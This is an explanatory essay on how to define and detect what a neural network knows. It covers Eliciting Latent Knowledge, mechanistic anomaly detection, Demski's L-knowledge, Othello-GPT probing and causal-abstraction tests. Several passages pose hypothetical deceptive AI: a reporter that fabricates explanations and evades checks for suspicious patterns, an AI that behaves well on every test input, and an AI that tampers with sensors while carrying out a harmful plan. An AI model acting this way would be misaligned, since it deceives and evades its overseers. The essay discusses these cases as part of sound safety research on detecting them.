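A suspicious pattern like this suggests that the reporter is inventing explanations for videos, so training could penalize such patterns. But a bad reporter could detect the patterns that people would find suspicious and change its answers to remove them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat, though they call their argument "very far from watertight".

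Researchers who try to interpret a network without training a reporter face the same choice. If a single neuron tracks the diamond, they can find it and check how it relates to other neurons. This is harder when familiar concepts are very complicated functions of the activations, especially if the translation is more complex than the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter can then easily "make up" the structure people are looking for. A sufficiently complicated interpretation could make a network appear to have human-like beliefs about diamonds when it has none, because the interpretation itself contains a model of human beliefs. Checking for consistency doesn't rule this out, since a good model of human beliefs is also consistent.

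### Working without a definition

Christiano and colleagues argue that their research can proceed without a definition. They play a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a case where it fails. The breaker must choose a clear case, such as a predictor that predicts every detail of a theft while its reporter reports that nothing happened. They had little doubt that the AI knew better in the failures they had found so far. They would consider it significant progress if the only remaining disputes were about what a model "really knows". They don't expect a formal definition of the problem until someone has solved it, and until then they rely on human judgment.

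This is a good defence of the search for a method, since medical researchers can reject a drug that kills most patients before they have agreed on a definition of health. It is a weaker defence of an argument that no method can work. The breaker can reject a single proposal by picking the clearest case in which it fails, but showing that every proposal fails requires a case that defeats all of them, and that case may not be clear.

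Suppose that a predictor stores everything about the diamond in encrypted form and decrypts it only as part of a scrambled calculation that produces the video. Suppose also that no feasible training method can find a reporter that reads this information. If the predictor knows where the diamond is, then no feasible training method can always recover what a network knows. If it doesn't know, the methods haven't failed, because there was no knowledge to recover. People's judgments about ordinary thefts don't settle whether the predictor knows, and the seven signs help only if we can say whether an encrypted feature is still a feature.

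Christiano and colleagues hoped that their game would end either with a method that seems to work or with a case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and makes success seem impossible. The second outcome would depend on this kind of judgment. Christiano later described candidates for such cases in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), where no approach would work because gradient descent couldn't learn the direct translator even from correct labels. The translator still exists in these cases, so the predictor counts as knowing the fact under unrestricted decodability, as it did in the case of the built-in key. It would not count as knowing the fact under a definition that also limited how the probe is learned.

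### From knowledge to explanation

By the end of 2022, Christiano and his co-workers had shifted almost entirely to examining why a predictor's outputs follow a pattern, an idea the 2021 report had left vague. They now asked whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

Normally, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because someone built an object that looks like the diamond. Even an atom-for-atom replica would count as an anomaly, since the arrangement's resistance to small disturbances would no longer explain why it is the same in both frames.

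The plan is to explain, in terms of the predictor's weights and the usual inputs, why it so often predicts an undisturbed diamond. For a new input, one then checks whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. Christiano calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It doesn't require translating the predictor's concepts into ours, because people only have to supply examples in which the diamond is almost always safe.

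Suppose the predicted diamond looks safe for three reasons in the training data: nobody tried to steal it (90% of cases), the vault stopped a thief (9.9%) or someone tampered with the camera (0.1%). We don't know which reasons are bad, but we are confident that bad ones account for at most 0.2% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.8% of cases could be the complete set of good ones. The other two reasons cover 99.9% without tampering, so the method treats a new case of tampering as suspect. It accepts successful defences because the remaining reasons would cover only 90.1% without them.

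If the vault had stopped a thief in only 0.1% of the training cases, the method would reject a clever defence as readily as a theft. Christiano considers this a severe problem, because people want an AI to protect the diamond in new ways. One possible remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A defence, whether old or new, makes the two sensors agree by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a thief has to tamper with each sensor. The method could trace the two readings back to the first cause they share, and treat that cause as the diamond's safety.

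He also proposes a test case in the Game of Life. In the training data, a second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first because a glider, a small moving pattern, travels from one to the other. On a new input, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same delay by coincidence. A successful method would distinguish the two cases even though the sensor readings are the same.

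This approach keeps the strongest part of the 2021 criteria, the requirement that a feature be causally responsible for success, and drops the question of what the network knows. But it now needs a definition of "explanation", and Christiano says he has no adequate one. A proof would be too much to ask for a complicated network, so he hoped to formalize a weaker kind of reasoning that new evidence can overturn. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report, about the project, and they discussed the hope that such a theory would define an anomaly mathematically.

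It hasn't done so yet. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a new, more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. In the more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of the center's researchers writes that anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

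The researcher illustrates the new goal with whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Let λ(n) be 1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. We want to estimate the average of λ over these numbers. Suppose we check a thousand of them and their values add up to 40. In sampling, we assume that the other numbers resemble the ones we checked, so we estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. If we instead assume that the values average zero and are unrelated to one another, our estimate for the rest stays at zero, and the estimated average is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

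The Center calls this kind of estimate mechanistic. The distinction matters for safety because a deceptive AI might behave well on every input anyone tries. An estimate worked out from the AI's weights could in principle reveal how often it would cause a catastrophe, even if no test had produced one.

So far the main results concern much simpler networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports significantly better estimates than sampling gives for wide networks with random weights. The method calculates how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the layers, without running the network on any particular input. This is progress on predicting what a network does, but a network with random weights hasn't learned anything about diamonds, so the results don't yet bear on whether an explanation could replace a definition of knowledge.

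The recent account also describes a limit on what anyone can learn from a finished network. Most cryptographers believe it's possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no polynomial-time observer could learn anything about the original except its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, efficient probes of its activations would reveal no more about the original network than its outputs do. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. A definition of knowledge based on these records would depend on the network's history as well as its activations and weights.

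## An encrypted book: limiting the translator's length and running time

People can use a direct translator to learn what a predictor has worked out only if they have enough computing power to run it. Christiano and colleagues penalized reporters for length and running time in order to favour the honest one. In March 2022 Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, instead used length and running time to define what the predictor knows.

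Demski's example is a book about SuperSort, an imaginary algorithm that sorts lists faster than any real one. Suppose we ask the book's owner to speed up a program that includes a sorting step. She can look up SuperSort, write it into the program and see whether it helps, so in a practical sense she knows how to write it. If her copy is encrypted and she has no key, she will have to try something else. A probe with no limit on its length or running time could read either copy. Demski concludes that information counts as knowledge only if someone can feasibly use it.

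Demski wanted this restriction because one of the worst cases Christiano and colleagues consider is a correct translation that is arbitrarily hard to compute. If such a case can arise, no feasible training method will always find the translator. Demski hoped to show that it can't arise, by defining knowledge so that translating it never takes too much computation. One commenter suggested that a method might count as a solution even if it were too slow to run, as exact algorithms for Bayes nets often are. Such a method might be mathematically satisfying, but nobody could use it today to check whether the diamond is safe.

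### Three levels

Demski describes three levels of difficulty, of which level 3 is the hardest. At level 3, the predictor counts as knowing everything that anyone could infer from its internal state, including conclusions that are only probable. If that state specifies how a row of dominoes is set up, the reporter has to know how they will fall, even if the predictor never computed that. The reporter would then know far more than the predictor, and computing its answers could require a simulation of unlimited detail.

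At level 2, the predictor knows a fact if a computationally close version of it could report the fact. The owner of the readable book meets this condition because she only has to open it, but the owner of the encrypted copy doesn't, because a version of her who could report its contents would need the key or an enormous amount of computing time.

At level 1, the predictor also has to know that it knows. Demski imagines being deluded into thinking that water is made of tiny demons, even though all his predictions about water match those of ordinary chemistry. A computationally close version of him could answer questions as a chemist would, so he knows chemistry at level 2. But he may not be aware of this, in which case he doesn't know chemistry at level 1.

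Level 1 is relevant to deception. Demski argues that to deceive someone, he would have to know that a close version of himself could tell the truth. If so, eliminating deception might not require recovering everything an AI knows at level 2. He also hoped level 1 would limit how hard the translator is to find, as well as how hard it is to run, but he had no idea how to formalize this.

It would also miss some important cases. Suppose the AI in the chemical plant adjusts its valve according to an internal estimate of the tank pressure, but does not represent the fact that it does so. An engineer who could read the estimate would learn something important, even though the AI would not have level 1 knowledge of the pressure.

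### L-knowledge

Demski's formal proposal is for level 2. It uses the predictor's execution trace, the record of everything the predictor computes in a given situation. A program reads the trace and outputs two bits. The first is 1 if the program is able to decide the fact in this situation and 0 if it opts out. If the first bit is 1, the second gives the answer. Let K be the program's length in bits and T its running time in steps. The predictor has L-knowledge of the fact in that situation if some such program has a first bit of 1 there and

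K + log T < L

The program must also be right in every situation where it doesn't opt out. With a base-2 logarithm, a six-bit program that runs for eight steps has a total of 6 + 3 = 9, so the predictor has L-knowledge for every L above 9.

The sum is known as Levin complexity, after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. There are about 2ᴷ programs of length K, so running each of them for T steps would take about 2ᴷ × T steps. The logarithm of that number is K + log T. The sum therefore measures the effort of finding the program by blind search and running it, provided that the searcher can recognize the right program.

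With the opt-out bit, a program may decline to answer in hard cases, but it must be right whenever it does answer. If the program had to be right in every situation, a predictor that missed a single theft would count as knowing nothing about the diamond, even in situations where it could tell where the diamond was. If the program only had to be right in the situation at hand, one of two tiny programs, one printing 1 and the other printing 0, would always succeed.

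Demski noticed that a program can still satisfy the definition trivially by recognizing only one situation. It compares the trace with a stored description, outputs the stored answer if they match and opts out otherwise. The program is never wrong, and it needs only enough length and running time to recognize that situation. For the network that copies a 2,048-bit number N, a program can store one particular N and one more bit for whether N's smaller prime factor ends in 3. Its length is 2,049 bits plus some short instructions. If L is 3,000, then by this definition the copier knows this fact about every N, although each N requires a different program. The same difficulty led Aaronson to define knowledge by families of questions instead of single ones.

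A minimum rate of answering would close this loophole. If a program had to answer in at least 1% of situations, for instance, it could no longer store one number and ignore the rest. But the minimum would also exclude real knowledge of rare events, such as a theft, which might happen in far fewer than 1% of situations.

The requirement that the program never be wrong also rules out a translator that is right 95% of the time. Demski mentions a relaxed version that would require only a certain percentage of correct answers. That version would also need a baseline, because if the diamond is safe in 95% of situations, a program that always outputs "safe" is right 95% of the time without reading the trace.

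Another commenter doubted that a suitable L exists. There are fewer than 2ᴸ programs shorter than L bits, so if each program always answers, at most about 2ᴸ facts can be L-known. Raising L allows more, but once L is large enough to describe the whole trace, the predictor counts as knowing everything. The commenter suspected that for any program small enough to fit in the universe, no L avoids both problems. The limit on the number of facts matters less, because even 300 bits allows more facts than there are atoms in the observable universe. The more serious problem is how large L can be before the definition becomes trivial, which can be checked with arithmetic.

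### What a limit lets in

The figures below are rough estimates and do not come from Demski. They are based on instructions of 500 bits for a simple program and 5,000 bits for a standard cipher, and on about a million steps (2²⁰) to decrypt a message. Trial division on a 2,048-bit number takes 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions of about 2²² steps each.

| Program | K | log₂ T | K + log₂ T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one activation | 500 | 10 | 510 |
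| Factor by trial division | 500 | 1,046 | 1,546 |
| Recognize one number and output a stored answer | 2,549 | 11 | 2,560 |
| Decrypt with a key written into the program | 5,128 | 20 | 5,148 |
| Decrypt by trying every key | 5,000 | 148 | 5,148 |
| Linear probe on 4,096 activations | 66,036 | 13 | 66,049 |

A program with a built-in key is longer by the key's 128 bits. A program that searches for the key may need 2¹²⁸ attempts, which adds 128 to log T. Both add the same amount to the sum of program length and log T, so writing down a secret and searching for it count as equally hard under L-knowledge. A usable-information measure limited to feasible predictors excludes the search but allows the built-in key if the sender reuses it. L-knowledge allows both or neither, and changing the key for each message makes no difference because the search works for any message.

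A limit of 1,000 gives sensible results in these examples. It excludes the factoring and decrypting programs, so the copying networks don't know the factors or the messages. A network that has worked out the factors has them in its trace, where a short program can read them. The trace also distinguishes the network that copies ciphertexts from the one that decrypts them near the end, because the second network's trace includes the decrypted message. Measuring usable information at an early layer could not distinguish them.

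The linear probe causes the problem. It needs one 16-bit weight for each of 4,096 activations, or 65,536 bits in total. A limit high enough to allow the probe also allows every other program in the table. It would also allow a 500-bit program that runs for more than 2⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with over 19,500 digits, so in practice decodability would again be unrestricted.

Some linear probes are much shorter. A probe that uses only ten of the 4,096 activations needs 12 bits to pick out each one and 16 bits for its weight, or 280 bits. With its instructions, it fits under the limit of 1,000. A probe that uses fifty activations needs 1,400 bits, and its total with instructions is higher than that of trial division. L-knowledge therefore works for facts that a network stores in a few places, but networks often spread a fact over many activations.

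A program's length also depends on the programming language, which is a problem when the limit is low. Translating between two ordinary languages changes K by a fixed amount, which hardly matters if K is in the billions. But if L is 1,000, a difference of a few hundred bits could determine whether a translator fits within the limit. A language could even include an instruction that decrypts with the sender's key, so that the key would add almost nothing to the program's length. Someone therefore has to choose the language before the sender chooses her key, just as cryptographers fix an extractor in advance.

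### Separate limits on length and time

When K and log T are added together, a program that is one bit shorter can run twice as long for the same total. Setting separate limits on length and running time prevents this trade. The limits could be, for example, 70,000 bits and 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion. The linear probe meets both, but trial division and the search for the key are far too slow. A fact that no feasible computation can reach therefore no longer counts as known just because a short program could eventually compute it.

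The program with a built-in key still passes, since it is shorter than the probe and runs fast. Lowering the length limit to 5,000 bits would exclude both the program and the probe. Lowering the time limit to a few thousand steps more than the probe needs might exclude decryption, but it would leave hardly any room for a reporter more complicated than a linear probe. So a limit on running time does roughly what usable information already did, and has the same weakness.

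Training can find the probe's 65,536 bits far more easily than the key's 128, because a probe with slightly wrong weights is still slightly useful. A program's length is a bad guide to how hard it is to find, unless blind search is the only way to find it. The problem statement by Christiano and colleagues addresses this difficulty more directly, by requiring the new training procedure to use about as much computation as the old one. It also requires the AI with its reporter to run in about the same time as the original AI, but it sets no limit on the reporter's length. A reporter with a secret key would then be acceptable only if training could discover the key with a reasonable amount of computation.

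Demski acknowledged that, under L-knowledge, finding the correct translator may be intractable even if it is easy to run. The same problem appeared in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s later plan to explain a predictor's behaviour. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano wrote that he had some intuition for why it should be possible to formalize explanations and check new cases against them, but no simple intuition for why anyone should be able to find the explanations. He considered finding them a natural candidate for the main technical risk.

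### How Christiano replied

In a comment, Christiano compared these levels with his own informal criterion, that the model must use the information to lower its loss. He thought this criterion would credit a model with knowing less than level 2 does, since a model may not use everything that a close version of it could report. He saw no such ordering between his criterion and level 1, since a model's behaviour might depend on an estimate of X without the model having any insight into that dependence.

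He also disagreed that a very complex translator makes the problem intractable. He argued that the translator can grow without limit as long as it doesn't grow faster than the predictor. For example, it could always have 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. Training the two together would then be only slightly harder than training the predictor alone. If knowledge consists of what the predictor uses, there is some hope that a reporter's complexity need not exceed the predictor's plus a term that depends on how people model the world.

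This reply makes any fixed L hard to defend. If the predictor takes 10¹³ bits to describe, a reporter with 0.1% of its complexity takes ten billion bits, which is enough to hold almost 80 million 128-bit keys. L would have to grow with the predictor, so a larger AI would count as knowing more facts merely because its limit was higher.

Rubi Hudson, who extended Demski's definition later in 2022, objected that the reporter may have to do calculations that the predictor never did. For example, the predictor might represent the diamond's location and the vault's boundaries without calculating whether the diamond is inside the vault. We would still like to say it knows the diamond is in the vault. But if we allow the reporter one further calculation, it is not obvious how many more to allow, and some questions need very long calculations.

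Hudson responded by grading knowledge according to how much work it takes to produce the answer. Most people know that 2 × 4 = 8 without thinking, and can work out that 26 × 37 = 962 in a minute or so. They could also describe a procedure for factoring a 2,048-bit number, but carrying it out would take longer than a lifetime. Hudson assigns each question an L-score, the lowest L at which an agent has L-knowledge of the answer. Anything the agent already has at hand does not add to the score. For instance, finding the sum of all primes below 100,000 takes a lot of adding from scratch, but much less if the agent already knows the sum of those below 99,000.

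The score removes the need to choose a cutoff for what counts as knowledge, and it fits the factoring example well, since the factors get a low score in the network that has computed them and a high score in the copier. But it doesn't remove the problem with linear probes. A fact spread across 4,096 activations can get a worse score than an encrypted one, even though people can decode the spread-out fact in an afternoon and can't decode the encrypted one at all.

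Hudson had a different objection to Christiano's criterion. Suppose the predictor infers that a thief has put a screen in front of the camera. Nothing that happens behind the screen will affect the picture from then on, so the predictor can't lower its loss by tracking the diamond. By Christiano's criterion, it would not know what happens there even if it represented every detail. Yet what happens behind the screen is exactly the kind of fact people want a reporter to reveal. If the screen might rip later, tracking what is behind it could lower the predictor's loss, but whether the predictor counts as knowing something shouldn't depend on the quality of the screen.

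### Knowledge for planning

Demski worried more that an AI might have real knowledge that isn't L-knowledge, because the definition would then let dangerous facts go unreported. He distinguishes two ways an AI could fail the vault's owner, which he calls malign negligence and malign use. In malign negligence, a burglar fools the sensors and takes the diamond, and the AI understands what is happening but does nothing because the theft doesn't affect its reward. In malign use, the AI uses its knowledge to carry out a harmful plan. For example, it might launch itself into space with the diamond while every sensor shows that all is well.

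L-knowledge suits the first case. An AI should not ignore critical information that it could have taken into account, and L gives a meaning to "could have". If the AI has L-knowledge of the theft, a close version of it would have used this information to protect the diamond. Otherwise, any such version would need too much computation to run or be too hard to find.

For the second case, Demski defines planning-knowledge. An AI has planning-knowledge of X if it can make plans that importantly rely on X, meaning that if X were different, it would act differently while achieving similar ends. He conjectures that planning-knowledge implies L-knowledge for some fairly low L. If so, a reporter that reveals everything the AI L-knows would also reveal the facts that any harmful plan relies on.

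The conjecture is easy to believe in simple cases. If an AI locks the left door whenever a burglar is on the left and the right door whenever he is on the right, a short program can read the burglar's position from the AI's choice of door. But suppose the AI has a million equally good ways of locking each door, and the two million actions are listed in a scrambled order, with no simple rule for telling which door each one locks. A program that reads the position from the action alone may then need a very long table. A short program would have to find the position elsewhere in the trace, and the AI may have scrambled it there too. Demski offers no proof that this can't happen, and whether it would violate the conjecture depends on how low "fairly low" is.

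### Informing people and judging an AI

Demski was much less worried about crediting the predictor with too much knowledge. If people can build a reporter that reveals every L-known fact, and everything the predictor knows is L-known, then the reporter is at least as informative as an honest translator. It may sometimes reveal a truth that the predictor didn't know, but someone who asks whether the diamond is safe wants a correct answer and has no reason to care whether the predictor or the reporter did the last part of the work.

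This argument works as long as someone can build the reporter. Under a limit of 70,000, a reporter that revealed every L-known fact would have to factor 2,048-bit numbers and break modern ciphers. Over-attribution is harmless in an answer, but in a specification it makes the reporter harder to build, and eventually impossible. When the aim is to inform people, the limit should therefore be as generous as the reporter's builders can manage.

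A generous definition of knowledge is a mistake when it decides whether an AI has broken a rule. Suppose the rule against actions that an AI knows to be catastrophic defines "knows" as L-knowledge with L at 70,000. In the rigged chemical plant, where the danger depends on a factor of a 2,048-bit number, a short program could eventually settle the question by trial division. The AI would therefore have broken the rule each time it opened the valve and caused an explosion.

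With L at 1,000, the AI counts as innocent, as it should. But a second AI that had worked out that the valve will explode would also count as innocent if it had spread the result over thousands of activations, where the shortest program that reads it takes 66,000 bits. An engineer who wants a warning can raise the limit and tolerate some surplus facts. An inspector has to choose between a high limit, which would mean blaming the first AI for an accident it could not foresee, and a low limit, which would mean clearing the second AI of an accident it did foresee.

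The law often separates what a person knew from what she should have known, and L-knowledge is closer to the second. An inspector could use it as a standard of care, choosing L by how much work she thinks an AI should do before it acts. She might expect the AI in the plant to read a pressure gauge and multiply two numbers, but not to factor a third number. To show that the AI knew of the danger when it opened the valve, she would need evidence about what it did with the information, because a program that could read the information would exist whether or not the AI used it.

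## Othello boards and untrained networks: requiring that the information be used

Christiano and colleagues counted causal use among their signs of knowledge. In the best-known test for it, researchers changed the decoded information inside a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, then observed the network's behaviour.

### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game.

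In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or A4, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. The network learned to predict the next move. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a version trained without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible openings, still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

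The moves determine the board, so if any decoder were allowed, even an untrained network would count as knowing the board, as long as it retained the moves. Li and colleagues used small probes, some linear and others with one hidden layer, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across the network's layers.

| Network | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) |
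|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about half the time. Probes on the untrained network did better because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. Adding a hidden layer to the probe nearly eliminated the errors on the network trained on random games but barely reduced them on the untrained one. The nonlinear probe was therefore probably not computing the board from the moves by itself.

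To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also receive information about the original board from earlier positions in the list, and then let the network complete its prediction.

If the altered board has five legal moves, the network's top five predictions should be exactly those moves. Each illegal move included and each legal move left out counts as an error. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game.

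This is strong evidence that the network uses its information about the board. Li and colleagues had trained the probe to predict the state of the board, not to produce moves. Their edit changed one square, and the network itself computed which moves had become legal.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Because their linear probes did so poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda and colleagues found that the difficulty came from the labels. The network predicts moves for black and white in turn, and both players follow the same rules, so it has to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, but not black discs from white ones. Relabeling the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" raised a linear probe's accuracy at the best layer from 75.0% to 99.6%. The nonlinear probe had reached 98.7% with the old labels.

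The linear probe failed because it can only compute weighted sums. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. This is the XOR function from the commander's cipher in another notation, and no weighted sum of m and t can compute it. A linear probe can still identify the empty squares. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that found all of them and guessed the colours of the rest would be right about 75% of the time, which is how well the linear probe did.

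The same probe family therefore gives opposite results for two questions about the same activations, although anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one answer into the other. If researchers had used only positions in which black was about to move, "black" and "mine" would have been the same label, and the linear probe should have succeeded. A restricted probe family can make a network seem to know less than it does because of how researchers frame the question, and they can't tell from a low score whether a better framing exists.

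Later experiments support the new labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe using these labels succeeds even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board layout, with similar features.

The new labels also made the edits simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method, and erasing a disc the same way left 0.02. They also found that some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so the network itself seems to distinguish "mine" from "yours".

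But the network doesn't always depend on a complete representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board can be decoded. It may be using a shortcut, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game. Editing the board representation at this stage still changes the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors. So a network may compute an answer mainly from other information and still change it when the represented fact is edited. A definition based on causal use has to specify whether a fact must have contributed to the actual answer or only be able to change it.

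### Swapping activations between two inputs

Researchers have a more general test for whether a network uses a variable the way a proposed algorithm does. Suppose a network must continue the sentence "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". One algorithm first determines whether the giver's name came first or second in the opening pair, then answers with the other name.

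An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses that intermediate variable. A researcher runs the network on the sentence about Juana and Kristi, then on one in which Tom and Anna come home and Tom gives someone a key. She picks the part of the activations that she thinks holds the variable and replaces its values in the first run with those from the second. With this change, the algorithm would treat the person named first as the giver and answer "Kristi". The swap succeeds if the network also answers "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed.

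The variable may be spread over many activations. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function φ that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. Let φ(h) = (v, r), where v is meant to hold the variable and r is everything else. With v₂ from the second run and r₁ from the first, the swapped activations are

h′ = φ⁻¹(v₂, r₁)

The network then continues from h′. If the network's output matches the algorithm's after every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Most researchers use linear alignment maps, but the definition doesn't require the maps to be linear.

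### The copying network uses the factors

If the alignment map is unrestricted, the causal test no longer shows that the network uses the information. For example, a network that only copies its input, a product of two primes, can pass the test for an algorithm that factors the number and then multiplies the factors back together. The alignment map factors the number in the activations and puts the two primes in separate coordinates, and the reverse map multiplies them.

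Suppose the network runs on 8051, which is 83 × 97, and on 7031, which is 79 × 89. Replacing 83, the smaller prime in the first run, with 79, the smaller prime in the second, gives 79 and 97. The reverse map multiplies them and writes the digits of the product, 7663, into the activations. The network then outputs 7663, as the roundabout algorithm would. With some bookkeeping to keep the map reversible, this works for any pair of inputs.

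By this test, the copier knows the factors and uses them, even though the alignment map does all the factoring and multiplying. If the numbers had 2,048 bits, nobody could feasibly run the map, but the definition requires only that the map exist.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. Their theorem has five assumptions:

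1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite sentences can.
2. The network is injective at every layer, so its activations always identify the input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

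Under these assumptions, any algorithm that performs the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the swaps use only values that real inputs can produce. The test therefore can't distinguish between different ways of doing the same task, but this doesn't imply that the network can do some other task.

The proof uses the fact that the activations identify the input. The alignment map can therefore compute the algorithm's variable and put it in one coordinate, while the other coordinates still identify the input. A swap then creates a combination that no real input produces, such as "the giver came first" together with everything else about a sentence in which Kristi came second. Ordinary inputs don't constrain where φ⁻¹ sends this combination, so φ⁻¹ can send it to activations that make the network answer "Kristi". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

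If an alignment map can be any reversible function, it can compute the answer itself, as an unrestricted probe can, and it can also supply activations that produce the required behaviour. Requiring that the network causally use the information therefore adds nothing unless the map is restricted.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training could find such maps. They ran the task about the two names on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. For the nonlinear maps, they trained reversible neural networks so that the swaps would produce the algorithm's answers.

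Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet interchange accuracy was perfect for models of every size before training. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because an untrained model violates its fifth assumption. The experiment shows that a learned map can supply an ability the network lacks.

As the network learned, simpler maps became accurate. The model with 410 million weights began to get the answers right at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model. The linear map's accuracy therefore tracked the network's ability much better than the eight-layer map's did.

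Learned maps didn't achieve everything the theorem guarantees. In another experiment, a small network received four groups of numbers and had to decide whether the first two groups matched and the last two did too, or neither pair matched. For an algorithm that begins by copying the first group, interchange accuracy stayed at about 50% even with nonlinear maps. Further experiments suggested that the activations held the necessary information but the maps were too small to use it.

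### What the map contributes

Sutter and colleagues compare their problem to the older dispute about probes. Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem's conclusion but may miss information, while a more powerful map may itself perform the computation attributed to the network. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the features of interest are linear.

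In these experiments, even a linear map's interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether swapping part of a linear representation can create an illusion by activating a parallel pathway. Defenders of the method reply that the apparent illusions depend on the definition of causality and may come from how researchers evaluate the swaps.

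Another reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their map failed on the new names. One would expect a map that matched the network's actual algorithm to work on those too. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also argue that philosophers should study computation and representation in connection with generalization and prediction.

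This requirement is useful in practice, but it isn't enough for a definition. The maps in the theorem work for every possible input, so they would pass any test of generalization, though they might not be learnable from a limited set of examples. A map could also succeed because the task is simple. With enough names in the training data, training might produce a map that applies the rule about givers to new names even when the network had learned nothing.

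The Othello experiments are less vulnerable to these objections. Nanda and colleagues edited a given square using the same list of numbers whatever the rest of the board looked like, so the network itself must have calculated which moves the change would make legal. Li and colleagues also made their edits without training a map on the moves those edits were supposed to produce. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to produce the same kind of output that they later scored, although they used fresh examples for the scoring.

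A causal test is most convincing when the edit supplies only the changed fact and the network computes the consequences. To meet this standard, the researcher has to show that the edit is too simple to compute the consequences itself. The network may store the fact in either linear or nonlinear form.

### Criteria for representation and belief

Philosophers have added conditions beyond causal use. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that part of a network represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. Othello-GPT does well on these criteria. When researchers edit its activations to represent a black disc as white, it outputs moves that would be legal if the disc were white.

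The possibility of misrepresentation matters because a mere correlation can't be mistaken. A videotape that shows a fake diamond doesn't wrongly believe the diamond is real. But if a network uses some activations to track the diamond, we can ask whether those activations are wrong in a particular case.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for belief in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The representation should generally be right, be consistent across logically related statements, and take the same form across different subjects, and the model should use it. Uniformity would count against a map that works for some names but fails for others.

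These criteria rule out many accidental correlations, but researchers still need to limit the map. If they can use any map, however complex, to determine which part of the network holds the information and how to edit it, they can get evidence of use even when the network doesn't use the information. Criteria such as coherence and uniformity are more informative when researchers apply them to a simple method of reading the activations, chosen in advance.

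### Readable at every layer, used at some

Even with simple edits, the information a probe can read may differ from the information a network uses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, compared the two in models trained on text and images. In text-only questions, they asked the models either to say whether a described walk ended where it began or to give the value of a logical expression.

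They took the difference between the model's average representations of text and images and scaled it to length one to get a direction v. They then removed the part of the activations h that lay along v, replacing h with h − (h·v)v. If the model used this direction to reason about space, removing it should make its answers about the walks worse and leave its answers about logic unchanged.

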